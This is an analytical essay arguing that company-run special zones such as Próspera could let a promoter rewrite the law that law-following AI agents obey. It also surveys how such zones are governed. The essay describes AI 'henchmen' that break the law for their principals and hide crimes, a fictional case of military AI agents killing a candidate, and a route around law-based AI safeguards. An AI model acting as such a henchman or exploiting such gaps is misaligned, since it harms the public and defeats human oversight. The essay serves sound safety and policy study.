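# Charter cities and privately governed zones as places to run AI outside ordinary law

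## The concern and the ideas it rests on

A special jurisdiction, or zone, is a territory inside a state where other rules replace some of the state's ordinary law. A charter city is a more ambitious kind of zone, a new city whose founding charter gives it different rules from the surrounding country. A zone gets its powers from the state it lies in, called the host state. In some zones, a private company called the promoter founds the zone, invests in it and organises its government. The best-known of these is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Supporters usually defend zones as a way to attract investment and try out better rules. Zones could also let people run AI systems in ways that ordinary law forbids.

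Suppose a company obtains a zone on the coast of a small country and writes most of its commercial code. The code lets firms operate without a human director, drops the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and allows personal data to be pooled without consent. The company then runs a hundred thousand AI agents from servers in the zone. Some manage firms that buy up competitors abroad. Others write to voters, journalists and officials in a dozen countries about the laws those firms want. The agents obey the law strictly, perhaps because no reputable developer sells any other kind. If an employee asks one to forge an invoice, it refuses because the zone's code forbids fraud, but it does the rest of the work because the code permits it.

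The concern in this case is that the company wrote the law that is supposed to restrain its use of AI. Nothing has malfunctioned. The case may be far-fetched, since the host state might never grant such powers, a later government might take them back, and the countries where the voters live have their own laws.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the idea of using law to restrain AI agents. It argues for building agents that loyally serve their principals (the people or organisations they act for), but "only within the bounds of the law". The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. AI companies were aiming to build such systems when the paper was written, but none was on sale.

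A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to achieve lawful ends. For example, a law-following agent told only to "win this contract" would not pay a bribe to do so, even though its principal had not ordered anything illegal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists two further senses of the term: the policy of requiring such design in certain settings, and the field of research that supports both the design and the policy.

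Earlier legal scholars mostly pictured this as programmers hard-coding a small set of rules into software. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that picture obsolete, since a model can read statutes and case law, reason about them and keep track of changes. The workshop proceedings report that GPT-3.5 earned at most a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades by spring 2025. This flexibility is a drawback when an agent can be moved to a zone. A fixed list of prohibitions would still apply there, but an agent that looks up the law in force can read a promoter's code as easily as a national one and will pick up each amendment the promoter makes.

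O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with what they call AI henchmen. A henchman is also loyal to its principal. It will often obey the law, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it will break the law whenever the benefit to its principal outweighs the legal consequences. They expect henchmen to be worse than human accomplices in several ways. A henchman can't be deterred by prison or persuaded to testify in exchange for a plea bargain. Its memory may be erasable, and it might hide its crimes even from its principal, who could then deny knowing of them. In one of their two fictional cases, a president losing an election race orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a legal duty to refuse the order and could have been prosecuted for obeying it.

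A third kind of agent, called intent-aligned, does what its principal intends. No one yet knows how to guarantee intent-alignment, and even a perfectly intent-aligned agent would act as a henchman for a principal who wanted one. Law-following adds a constraint that the principal cannot switch off. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to base that constraint on law rather than a developer's own moral code, largely because they regard democratically made law as more legitimate.

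Agents in the imagined zone are still bound by the side constraint and still refuse to forge invoices, but their principal, the promoter, now partly decides what the constraint requires. Where the promoter has written the rule, a law-following agent and an intent-aligned one will tend to behave alike, because the rule already reflects what the promoter wants. If the promoter controlled every rule, there would be no difference between them.

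O'Keefe and colleagues say the case for law-following is strongest where agents exercise government power, and that they are unsure about other settings. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) hold no strong opinion on how to regulate agents with private principals, reasoning that law enforcement and civil suits can do much of the regulating after the fact. A zone's promoter fits neither category well, because it is a private company with some of the powers of a government. To the extent that it also organises the zone's courts and police, enforcement after the fact is a weaker check on it than on an ordinary firm.

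### Which laws, and whose

O'Keefe and colleagues close with a research agenda of ten questions, the second of which is which laws a law-following AI should have to follow. They answer briefly that refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, that obeying literally every law might be too burdensome, and that legislatures will probably need to write new laws for agents. They do not discuss how an agent should choose between the laws of different places. In a footnote, they assume that every act in their fictional cases falls within the jurisdiction of the United States.

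The workshop proceedings do not discuss the choice either. Their only remark on the subject is that, because law varies by jurisdiction, an evaluation of an AI system's legal reasoning is tied to the jurisdiction the evaluation was designed for.

Two other items on the agenda come close. One is how an agent should decide whether an act is lawful when the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, provided it does not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, because none of these affects whether the act is legal. The proviso is sensible, but it does not cover a promoter that changes the zone's code by the proper procedure, because that does change what is legal there. The other item is concentration of power. They imagine a single trial judge whose ruling alters the behaviour of every law-following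 agent in the country, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. They worry that control over the law becomes control over the agents. The judge in their example acts in good faith and is not the agents' principal, whereas in the zone one company would both control the law and be the agents' principal.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, directly ask which place's law an AI system should follow. As possibilities, they list the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions are. They also ask who should have the authority to decide, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. They suggest starting from conflict of laws, the established rules for deciding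 which state's law governs an act connected to several states, and leave the details to future work.

The proposed tests give different answers for the imagined zone. Tests based on the location of the servers or the deploying company select the promoter's code, because both are in the zone. A test based on affected people selects the law of a dozen other countries, where the voters and journalists who receive the messages live. The developer may be in yet another place, such as California. A company can choose where to put its servers but has much less choice about where the people it wants to influence live, so the test an agent's designers adopt greatly affects how freely the company can choose which law the agent follows.

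Kolt and colleagues also describe a design in which an AI system obeys the rules that would bind a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules formally apply to machines. This closes one loophole, since law today imposes duties on persons and an AI agent is not a person. It does not settle which jurisdiction's law applies, because a human employee in the zone would face the same uncertainty when emailing a foreign voter.

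The gap exists in industry practice as well as in scholarship. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and requires them to comply with "applicable laws". When several states have competing claims to govern an act, legal rules determine which law applies. Where those rules give no clear answer, it is also unclear which laws the models must follow.

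### Harm that breaks no law

The harm in the imagined case resembles the one Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, rather than a crime like the attack on the campaign bus. They described a slow loss of people's collective influence as AI replaces human participation. They start from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without them. Firms need workers, and wages give workers money to steer what firms produce. If AI does most of the work, that influence shrinks along with the wages. In culture, people have always made, selected and passed on ideas. AI systems could take over much of that, and the ideas that spread best might serve people badly. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that can get its revenue and staff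 from AI has less reason to heed its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to deepen losses in the others, for instance when economic power buys political influence. All of this could happen without any AI system seizing power or wanting to.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a smaller version of the same mechanism. They observe that a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and bureaucrats, any of whom may refuse, and that replacing them with loyal machines removes an old safeguard against tyranny. Law-following design is meant to restore that safeguard, but it does so only in part, because human staff can also resist lawful orders by resigning, striking or working slowly, whereas a law-following agent would carry out a lawful order even if it was unpopular.

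This is why disempowerment may break no law. Law mostly regulates particular acts by particular people. It is not an offence for a firm to replace its clerks with software, for a website to publish articles written by AI, or for a ministry to automate its correspondence. Any damage comes from many such acts combined, and no single act has a victim who could sue.

If so, a law-following AI would let the process run in an ordinary country as well. A zone would probably add two things. First, it could drop rules in ordinary law that slow the process down or keep it visible, such as duties of disclosure, limits on the use of personal data and requirements that a human being answer for a company. Second, it could prevent the people affected by its rules from changing them. Citizens of a democracy who see their influence slipping can vote for new restrictions, which law-following agents under that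 country's law would then obey. Where a promoter controls amendments to a zone's code, residents may have no such vote, and people abroad almost certainly have none.

Gradual disempowerment is a contested forecast. It also describes pressures on whole societies, so it is not obvious that anything done from one small territory would matter much.

### The argument in four premises

These ideas combine into an argument against relying on law-following AI. The version below is a reconstruction that takes its account of law-following AI as a safeguard from O'Keefe and colleagues, and its standard of harm from Kulveit and colleagues. Its claims about zones rest on the law and history of zones.

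1. A wealthy principal can obtain a zone whose rules it writes.
2. The zone survives long enough to matter.
3. A law-following AI would accept the zone's rules as its governing law.
4. AI run from the zone could do what other law forbids, with effects large enough to weaken collective human control.

If all four hold, law-following fails as a safeguard against principals of this kind.

The first two premises are about states and investors, and the evidence for them is legal and historical. The third is partly about legal doctrine and partly about a design decision that developers have not yet settled. The fourth is a prediction. Some of the premises can be partly true. For example, a promoter might control commercial law but not criminal law. How long a zone must last to satisfy the second premise depends on how fast AI can produce lasting effects, so a zone that lasted five years might satisfy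 it even if it failed as a city.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that alignment to law will always be sufficient by itself, and Kolt and colleagues call it a "lower bound" that other safeguards should supplement, so the argument does not refute anything they assert. It does challenge the idea of a lower bound, because a principal who can rewrite the law can lower that bound. It does not affect the central case for law-following agents in government, because an order to assassinate a rival candidate in the United States is unlawful there whatever a zone's code provides.

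The argument is strongest in a world where law-following AI has largely succeeded. If AI henchmen, agents that will break the law for their principals, are easy to buy, a principal willing to break the law has little need of a zone, except perhaps to avoid prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for henchmen and suggest ways to exclude them, including chips that run only certified law-following agents and government agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones. The better these measures worked, the more useful a zone would be to someone who wanted to get around them. Agents in the zone could hold valid certificates and still follow a code that their principal had written, unless the certifying body also specified whose laws count.

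## Kinds of special jurisdiction and the legal powers each holds

According to the first premise of the argument, a wealthy principal can obtain a zone whose rules it writes. How much the principal would gain depends on which powers the host state has handed over. These form a rough ladder, from the powers that host states grant most readily to the one they almost never grant:

1. Tax and customs relief: the host state charges lower taxes and duties inside the zone, while its other laws apply in full.
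2. Its own permits: the zone's authority, instead of national or local officials, decides what people may build and which activities may start.
3. Its own civil and commercial law: the zone has separate rules on contracts, companies, property and liability for harm, and often on the regulation of business.
4. Its own courts: judges appointed for the zone decide disputes under that law.
5. Its own police and criminal law: the zone decides which acts are crimes and can use force against people who commit them.
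6. Recognition as a state: other states treat the territory as sovereign, so it can sign treaties and has no host state to take its powers away.

Zones do not always gain powers in this order, and many hold only part of a power. It also matters who writes the rules and who can revoke them, because a company may operate in a zone with broad powers but control none of those powers.

### Tax relief and permits

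An ordinary special economic zone has fewer legal powers than most other kinds of special jurisdiction. The World Bank defines such zones as areas inside a country "where the rules of business are different". *Beyond Freeports* (Kichanova, 2025) adopts this definition in arguing for self-governing cities in Britain. Freeports are a simple kind of zone where firms can import goods, work on them and export them again without the usual customs rules. Governments grant and withdraw this status as they please. Britain introduced freeports in the 1980s, chose not to renew their licences in 2012, and later announced a new set.

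China made Shenzhen a special zone in 1980 and used it to try out market reforms that it could not yet introduce nationally. Businesses there received tax relief and also operated under substantively different rules from the rest of the country, though the state wrote those rules and could have withdrawn them.

Tax relief would mainly save an AI operator money. Duty-free chips make a data centre cheaper to build, but they do not change what an AI agent may lawfully do, so a law-following agent in a freeport would still obey national law.

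Companies in the United States have gone further and obtained control of permits. In 1967, Florida created the Reedy Creek Improvement District on the land near Orlando where Disney World now stands. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank critical of such districts, says the state gave Disney control over land use and safety regulation there and left the company to monitor its own compliance. Only landowners could sit on the district's board, so Disney temporarily deeded five-acre plots to candidates it approved of and took the land back when they left office. This arrangement lasted until 2023, when the Florida legislature let the governor appoint the board during a quarrel between Disney and Governor Ron DeSantis.

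In 2025, residents of SpaceX's launch site on the Texas coast, nearly all of them company employees or their relatives, voted by a large majority to turn it into a city called Starbase. All the city's commissioners are current or former SpaceX employees. They soon approved the company's request for gates that shut out the public, and the city covered its first costs with a $1.5 million loan from SpaceX. A state law of June 2025 also lets the city close highways and public beaches during launches without asking the county. Starbase is still subject to Texas and federal law, and the state legislature can take back the powers it gave the city.

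Controlling permits would help an AI operator build faster. Data centres need land, power and water, and neighbours may object to sharing them. The Roosevelt Institute cites reporting that Google's data centres used 29% of one Oregon city's water. A company that runs the local government can approve its own buildings, but it has no say over the rules that govern what its AI agents do.

### Civil law and courts

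The clearest cases of a territory with its own civil law and courts are two financial districts in the United Arab Emirates. Lutter recounts in *Local Governments Are Changing the World* that Dubai's leaders thought Islamic law poorly suited to modern banking, so they hired a British judge to oversee the import of common law, the English tradition in which courts build up the law through their decisions, for the Dubai International Financial Centre. Abu Dhabi followed with the Abu Dhabi Global Market. Both zones have their own English-language courts. Federal Law No. 8 of 2004 exempts such financial zones from federal civil and commercial law but not from federal criminal law.

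Firms in the Gulf zones do not write the law. The ruler of Dubai enacts the financial centre's statutes, Abu Dhabi's zone applies English common law directly, and the governments that created the zones could abolish them. The zones therefore support only half of the first premise. A state may replace its whole commercial law, including the courts, in one district to attract investment, but a bank that dislikes a rule there has to lobby to change it, much as it would in London.

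Nevada came closer to letting a company govern. In 2021 its governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed "innovation zones", which technology companies could form in return for large investments. Each zone would have separated from its county and been governed by a board of three supervisors, two of them nominated by the company. A zone with fewer than 100 registered voters would not have had to hold general elections, and zones could have set up their own justice courts. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the plan was championed by Blockchains LLC, a cryptocurrency company that had bought 67,000 acres near Reno and had given $60,000 to Sisolak's campaign and allied committees. Sisolak backed away from the plan after it met opposition, and the company gave up its planned city.

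Even if the bill had passed, the board would have had mostly the powers of a county, which do not include writing company law. A justice court is Nevada's lowest court and hears small claims and minor offences. The proposal is better evidence of how little control residents might have than of how much law a company could change.

An AI operator would probably want power over civil and commercial law more than any other power on the ladder. Most rules about AI are civil or regulatory, and cover what a firm must disclose, how it may use personal data, which products need approval and who pays when a system causes harm. Everything the promoter changed in the imagined zone falls under this power, so a promoter who held nothing above it could run almost the whole scheme, at least as far as the zone's own law is concerned.

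Courts would give the promoter more control. An agent that settles unclear law by predicting how a court would rule might have to predict the rulings of judges its own principal helped choose. This worry is weaker in Dubai, where the government appoints the judges rather than a tenant firm.

### Freedom Cities

Donald Trump proposed ten "freedom cities" on US federal land during his 2023 campaign, with a national contest to award the charters. Supporters have since used the name for quite different things. *Freedom Cities* (Lutter, 2025), written for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes such projects, describes new urban districts with quicker permits, lighter environmental review and tax incentives. That would put them on the lower two rungs.

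Bloomberg Law's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025) describes a proposal that goes much further, exempting the cities from the federal tax code and from nearly all federal environmental, healthcare and labour law. It comes from Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, who was working on the cities' legal basis with the Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for them. His proposal relies on the property clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress make rules for land the federal government owns. The government would keep ownership and set the rules, while companies and individuals could hold a form of title. States would have about as little power there as over a military base. Andrew Mergen, an environmental lawyer at Harvard, agreed that Congress has the authority to grant exemptions on this scale.

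Bell's cities would be exempt from many laws, but companies would not write the replacement rules. The secretaries of Commerce, Treasury and the Interior would govern the cities, and a later Congress could repeal the whole scheme. An AI operator would be free from state regulation, including any state rules on AI, for as long as these three political appointees agreed. This could be valuable to a company with connections in the cabinet. Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis* lists data centres among the facilities that supporters now want to build there.

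No freedom city exists yet. Headley (2026), in *Despite some outside activity, Trump hasn't moved to advance 'freedom cities'*, rated the promise as stalled in February 2026. No bill before Congress mentioned the cities, no site had made tangible progress, and Trump had not spoken about them publicly since 2023, though the Frontier Foundation said that drafts were circulating. ABC News' *Trump administration to pursue public land sales* (2026) describes a different plan, set out by the administration in November 2026, to sell public land to states, tribes and local governments. Bell's legal theory depends on federal ownership, so it would not cover land sold this way.

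### Police and criminal law

Host states usually keep control over criminal law. Rodriguez (2026) defends such projects in *Privatized cities are experiments in freedom, not feudalism*, and notes that even the Honduran zones, including Próspera, must follow national criminal law and international treaties.

Olivier Janssens, a Belgian who made a fortune in Bitcoin, wants to build a zone called Destiny on about 2,670 acres of the southern coast of Nevis, a Caribbean island. *The island that gave America a founding father* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives this as nearly 12% of the country, St Kitts and Nevis, but 2,670 acres is about 12% of Nevis alone. The legal basis is the *Special Sustainability Zones Authorisation Act, 2025* (National Assembly of Saint Christopher and Nevis, 2025), which allows the prime minister to create a zone by signing an agreement with a developer. The island's own government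 must also approve any zone on Nevis.

The Act provides for two classes of rule, both of which start out in the agreement. "Zone laws" take effect only once the national legislature has passed them, and for a zone on Nevis the island's legislature must pass them too. Those who govern the zone may add to or amend "zone bylaws" without the approval of either legislature. The Act does not define where a law ends and a bylaw begins, so the class a rule falls into depends largely on how the parties draft the agreement. If they put a duty to disclose the use of AI in a bylaw, the developer might be able to remove it without a vote in any legislature.

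The Act also lists matters that the state must keep, including foreign affairs, defence, citizenship, national elections and the constitutional jurisdiction of the higher courts. The list does not name criminal law or policing, but it does include any power that the constitution makes non-transferable. According to ABC News' *Tiny Caribbean island turns to Bitcoin tycoon to help save its economy* (2026), the proposed zone would have its own security force and a "Code of Destiny" covering civil matters and criminal procedures. In the Nevis Island Administration's *NIA, Federal Government Resolve Outstanding Issues to Advance Destiny SSZ Project*, however, Premier Mark Brantley promises that the public prosecutor will keep authority over criminal matters and the police commissioner over policing.

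SKNVibes' *Nevis moves closer to Destiny project as agreement heads to public consultation* (2026) reports that the parties had still not signed the agreement on 26 November 2026, when Brantley announced that the text would go to the public for comment. If they do sign, the government may revoke the zone's status when the agreement ends or changes materially, or when the developer misses its targets. A new government's opposition to the zone is not a ground for revocation. A new legislature could presumably repeal the Act, though the government might have to pay compensation.

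As long as the host state keeps control of criminal law, a law-following AI agent in the zone will refuse orders to commit fraud, break into computers or hurt people, because these are crimes there as in the rest of the country. This protection is substantial, since killing a rival candidate, for example, would still be murder in Próspera or on Nevis. But it offers little against gradual disempowerment, which may involve no crime.

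### Claims to be a state

Some projects aim to do without a host state. Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 to promote seasteads, which are settlements built at sea. They hoped that new societies in international waters would compete for residents by offering better government. A "network state" would begin as an online community, acquire land and eventually seek recognition as a state. No project of either kind has been recognized, and neither has Sealand, a former sea fort off the English coast.

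These projects tend to move back towards ordinary law. By 2017 the Seasteading Institute was negotiating with French Polynesia for a special zone in the territory's own protected waters. Praxis, a company that calls itself a digital nation, considered Greenland, and its co-founder, Dryden Brown, said he had gone there "to try to buy it". In September 2026 it settled on a site in Uruguay. Brown had once said the project needed a special legal environment, but it will now operate under existing Uruguayan law and will not seek its own governance for now, according to 張's 2026 article *科技烏托邦主義者 為後AI時代打造新城*.

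Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus and co-founder of the military technology company Anduril, revealed a seastead called SLAB in November 2026. The open-sea platform is meant for industries such as oil refining and medical research. TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026) describes it as beyond the reach of state and local laws, which would leave federal law in place, but also calls it sovereign. Luckey denied that it was a floating data centre. He and some friends invested in it in 2017, and it is far from complete.

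Recognition would free an AI operator from a host state that might reverse its policy, which no zone can do. Recognition would be less useful for changing the rules on AI, because a promoter can do that with civil law alone. An unrecognised claim may be useless, since an agent looking for the law in force would have no reason to treat the claimant's rules as law.

### Romer's proposal and the company-run zone

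The modern charter city began with a 2009 talk in which the economist Paul Romer proposed that a poor country set aside land for a new city and a rich country guarantee its rules. No company would write the law. Canada, for example, might guarantee a city in Haiti and in effect bring Canadian institutions there. People would move in if they preferred those rules to the ones at home. Investors could rely on the guarantor's promises if they doubted the host country's.

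A company-run zone replaces the guarantor country with a promoter, which has different incentives. Under Romer's plan, Canada would lend the city rules that it already applies to its own citizens, who can vote to change them. A company running AI agents there would face something like Canadian law on data and consumer protection and could not amend it, so the first premise would fail. A promoter writes new rules for a place where it also owns land and does business, and it profits if those rules suit its customers.

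Romer had trouble finding a host country. He met the president of Madagascar in December 2008, when public anger was growing over a separate plan to lease a tract the size of Connecticut to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years. Protests turned into riots, guards killed 28 marchers outside the presidential palace, and the president resigned soon afterwards.

Honduras went further and, inspired by Romer, passed a law in 2011 that allowed charter cities. In September 2012 Romer publicly cut ties with the project. According to Lutter, he did so because the government never legally created the Transparency Commission in which it had promised him a role, and because a Honduran agency had signed a memorandum with a private company that wanted to build a city. Without Romer or the commission, the project had no outside check. Honduras passed a new law in 2013, under which Próspera later arose.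 Lutter says Romer later seemed to accept charter cities without a guarantor country.

### The case for zones as a route out of poverty

Defenders of zones focus mostly on poverty and growth. They argue that bad rules keep countries poor, and that national governments struggle to change them because so many interests depend on them. A new city on empty land has few such interests. A government can try a reform there at small risk and copy it elsewhere if it works. The city can also help pay for itself, because good rules make land more valuable. Lutter notes that land values in Chicago rose more than 30,000-fold in the city's first hundred years.

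China is the main evidence. Shenzhen had 30,000 residents in 1980 and attracted more than half of all foreign direct investment in China in 1981. When Lutter wrote, around 2018, its metropolitan area had about 23 million people. Within four years of creating the first zones, the government extended similar policies to 14 coastal cities, and by 1992 to the capitals of the inland provinces. The World Bank estimates that growth has lifted some 800 million Chinese people out of poverty since 1980. Dubai is the other favourite example. Kichanova credits its financial centre with helping to cut oil's share of the emirate's GDP to below 1%.

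It is hard to say how much of this the zones caused. Lutter concedes that no country except China, and arguably Dubai, has achieved sustained growth through them. India's 2005 zone law was modelled on China's in theory but changed little in practice. Sarah Moser of McGill University, replying to Lutter, called the appeal to China cherry-picking. China had produced 25% to 35% of the world's output for much of recorded history, and when it reopened after decades of isolation, foreign firms were eager to get in. Shenzhen may have sped up a recovery that was likely anyway.

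Moser also observed that the projects that get built tend to have strong, authoritarian states and well-connected corporations behind them, while libertarian founders have mostly failed. Shenzhen and the Gulf zones, the best evidence for zones, fit that pattern because governments wrote their rules. They are therefore weak evidence that a zone run by a promoter would succeed.

Wisconsin's deal with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn gives some reason for doubt. The state offered at least $3 billion in subsidies for a factory, along with exemptions from state environmental rules. It also planned to let Foxconn alone appeal adverse rulings directly to the state's supreme court, but dropped the idea after a public outcry. The promised 13,000 jobs never came. Foxconn's site was not a self-governing zone, but the state similarly gave up rules in exchange for investment that the company could later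 scale down.

Rodriguez, an advocate of such places, answers the complaint that they are undemocratic by arguing that people who dislike Próspera need not go there and can leave if they do. In a foreword to Kichanova, the economist Kristian Niemietz adds that a shopping centre is not a democracy either, yet it has to please its customers to survive. This is a fair reply for residents who have somewhere else to go, but a weaker one for people who work in a zone and live outside it. In Anaheim, California, a union representing workers at Disney's original park won a local ballot measure that raised their pay to $18 an hour. Workers at Disney World in Florida commute into a special district and, as the Roosevelt Institute points out, have no such vote. The right to leave also does not help people who have never entered the zone, such as foreign voters who get messages from AI agents running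 there.

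## How Próspera makes and enforces its own rules

Próspera is a good test of the first premise because Honduras let it replace most national law and a private company organised its government. Erick Brimen and Gabriel Delgado founded that company, Honduras Próspera Inc. (the promoter), in the US state of Delaware in 2017. The zone's legal basis is now in dispute. Honduras repealed the zones' founding statute in April 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled against the zones in September 2024, according to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ruling in the promoter's case against Honduras at the World Bank's arbitration centre. Próspera maintains that its rights survived both, and it has continued to issue rules.

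### What Honduras gave and what it kept

In 2013 the National Congress amended three articles of the Honduran constitution. Article 294 allowed Congress to create special zones alongside departments and municipalities, Article 303 added courts for those zones to the judiciary, and Article 329 gave the zones legal personality, their own finances and administrative autonomy. The National Congress of Honduras' *Ley Orgánica de las Zonas de Empleo y Desarrollo Económico (ZEDE)* (2013) then set out the details of these zones, each called a Zone for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDE. Congress could change this organic law only by a two-thirds vote. In thinly populated parts of the coastal departments, landowners could bring their land into a zone by making a declaration before a notary, without a local vote. Próspera started this way in December 2017 on 4.7 acres.

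Article 41 is the most valuable provision for an AI operator. It lists the only national laws that apply inside a zone: criminal law and the laws on national symbols and the territorial sea. Honduran company, contract and consumer law are not on the list, so the zone can write its own. Even criminal law applies only until Congress approves a substitute, and Article 22 already requires each zone to have its own police, prosecutors and prisons.

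Honduras nevertheless kept a good deal:

- The constitution and Honduras's treaties, so far as they are applicable, rank above the organic law, which ranks above the zone's own rules.
- Six articles of the constitution apply in full. Articles 10, 11 and 12 concern the national territory, Article 13 makes sovereignty over it inalienable, Article 15 endorses the principles of international law, and Article 19 forbids treaties or concessions that damage the country's territorial integrity, sovereignty or independence.
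- The national government keeps control of sovereignty, the administration of justice, territory, defence, foreign relations, elections, identity documents and passports.
- National criminal law applies, including the law on extradition, unless Congress approves a replacement.
- Zones must respect human rights and international labour treaties. At least 90% of an employer's workers must be Honduran, unless Congress agrees to an exception.
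- The zone must pay 12% of its tax revenue into funds for the judiciary, the armed forces, municipalities and other national purposes.

Little of this would hinder the code in the imagined zone. The hiring rule covers employees, and a firm staffed by AI agents might have almost none. National control of elections could matter if the agents wrote to Honduran voters, but it would not protect voters in other countries.

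### CAMP and the technical secretary

The organic law puts two authorities over each zone, the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP, from its Spanish initials) and a technical secretary, who is the zone's chief executive. CAMP has 21 seats. The president appointed its first members and Congress ratified them, but CAMP fills later vacancies itself. It approves or rejects the zone's rules and proposes the candidates from whom the national judiciary chooses the zone's judges. It also appoints the technical secretary and can dismiss them. The secretary must be Honduran by birth and serves a seven-year term.

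In sparsely populated areas, the promoter proposes the technical secretary. Honduras Próspera Inc. says in its main pleading against Honduras, the *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), that it nominated Tristan Monterroso, a pastor from Roatán who held 3% of its shares and agreed to put them in a blind trust. Jorge Colindres succeeded him in January 2022.

The zone's charter ties the technical secretary more closely to the promoter. CAMP approved the current version in 2019, and a law firm has posted it online as Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws of "Prospera ZEDE"* (2026). When residents elect a technical secretary, candidates must sign an agreement with the promoter before they can run. Every technical secretary must also promise the promoter, within three days of taking office, to obey the charter. If one fails to do so, a majority of the zone's council can vote for removal,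 which takes effect unless CAMP objects within 45 days.

### Nine seats and six votes

The technical secretary can make rules only with the consent of the Próspera Council, which has nine seats, including the technical secretary's own. The promoter chooses four members. The charter assigns the other four seats to residents, but landowners choose two of these members until Próspera has more than 6,000 residents per square kilometre. Until August 2025, landowners had one vote for every square metre they owned. By January 2022, the promoter and its affiliates had brought 1,006 acres into the zone, which would have given them about four million votes if they owned all of it. Since August 2025, the zone's own rules have determined whether and how landowners vote.

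Próspera ZEDE's official website lists seven council members: the technical secretary, four people chosen by the promoter and two chosen by property owners. It lists nobody chosen by residents at large. Every rule needs six votes, so the promoter's four trustees can block any rule, and they can pass one if the technical secretary and one of the property owners' trustees join them. Brimen is the council's secretary, and except in emergencies the council has no quorum unless he or his designee attends. Dismissing him from that post takes five votes, but choosing a successor takes six.

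The council can also pass rules in writing, without meeting. Próspera ZEDE's *Resolution Approving Updated Agreements of Coexistence* (2021) includes a roll call for recording each trustee's vote. The first three names on it are Monterroso, Brimen and Delgado. In the promoter's early days, these three men or companies they represented held all its shares.

CAMP can still stop a rule. The organic law requires the technical secretary to send it the zone's rules for approval or rejection, but under the charter, which CAMP approved, a rule counts as approved if CAMP does not respond in time. CAMP has 60 days to reject a statute and 15 days to reject a regulation that fills in a statute's details. The charter does not require the zone to submit temporary ordinances, or resolutions about its internal affairs.

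Residents gain power as the zone grows. According to Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera*, they will eventually elect five of the nine council members, while the promoter's four protect long-term decisions from short-term political incentives. Passing a rule takes six votes, so the five elected members could not pass one on their own. Once Próspera has more than 10,000 residents, they can repeal rules by referendum. Repealing a new rule takes a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the rule. Residents also have a right to amend the charter, though Impunity Observer reports that amendments require two-thirds of the council and CAMP's agreement.

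### How a business chooses its regulation

The General Service Provider, a company that the promoter formed in 2019, handles day-to-day administration. It runs registries and collects taxes in return for fees and a share of the revenue, under a contract that can last 50 years. The charter does not let it control the police or courts. The promoter calls this work "governance as a service" and describes it as its main business.

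Próspera leaves more of the choice of rules to firms than most states, which write rules for an industry in advance and then inspect the firms in it. According to its help pages, Próspera's Industrial Regulation Statute prohibits conduct likely to cause injury. A firm in an industry that other countries regulate can get a safe harbour (legal protection for those who keep to a set standard) by following the relevant rules of Honduras or any of 35 other countries. A company that already complies with its home country's rules may therefore need to change almost nothing.

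A firm can instead propose its own "optimal regulations" to the technical secretary and the council. The proposed rules must protect people at least as well as the benchmark countries' rules do.

A firm can also rely on common-law liability, backed by compulsory insurance. It is then liable under the Roatán Common Law Code for any harm it causes, and a claimant may be able to recover triple damages or reach the owners' personal assets. In theory the insurer acts as a regulator, because it must pay for accidents and so has a reason to inspect the firm before covering it. Próspera says that "private insurers replace monopoly regulators", but its account names no insurer. The Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More*, a sympathetic commentary, called the system untested and asked how enforcement through liability would work in practice.

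Insurance works best for harms that someone can trace and price, such as an AI agent losing a client's money. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, because no single victim could make a claim.

The General Service Provider (GSP), an affiliate of the promoter, also helps decide what counts as negligence. Its acting manager set a provisional enforcement policy on reasonable care in the construction industry in Próspera ZEDE's *GSP Provisional Determination on the RCLC Standards of Reasonable Care* (2025). A similar policy for AI could strongly affect when an operator has to pay damages.

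### Private arbitration

The organic law sends disputes over contracts and property to compulsory arbitration, unless both sides agree to go to court. Criminal cases and cases about children stay with the courts. An arbitrator's award has the force of a court judgment, and the loser can challenge it only by asking for it to be annulled.

The default arbitration provider is the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company that the promoter formed in 2019 with retired American judges and other legal experts. Its arbitrators have included a former justice of the Arizona Supreme Court. In its pleading, the promoter treats the centre as one of the affiliates it owns or controls, and says the centre exists partly to make a profit. The centre also hears claims against the zone and the General Service Provider, unless the parties have agreed on another forum. Its awards in public proceedings can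 become precedents.

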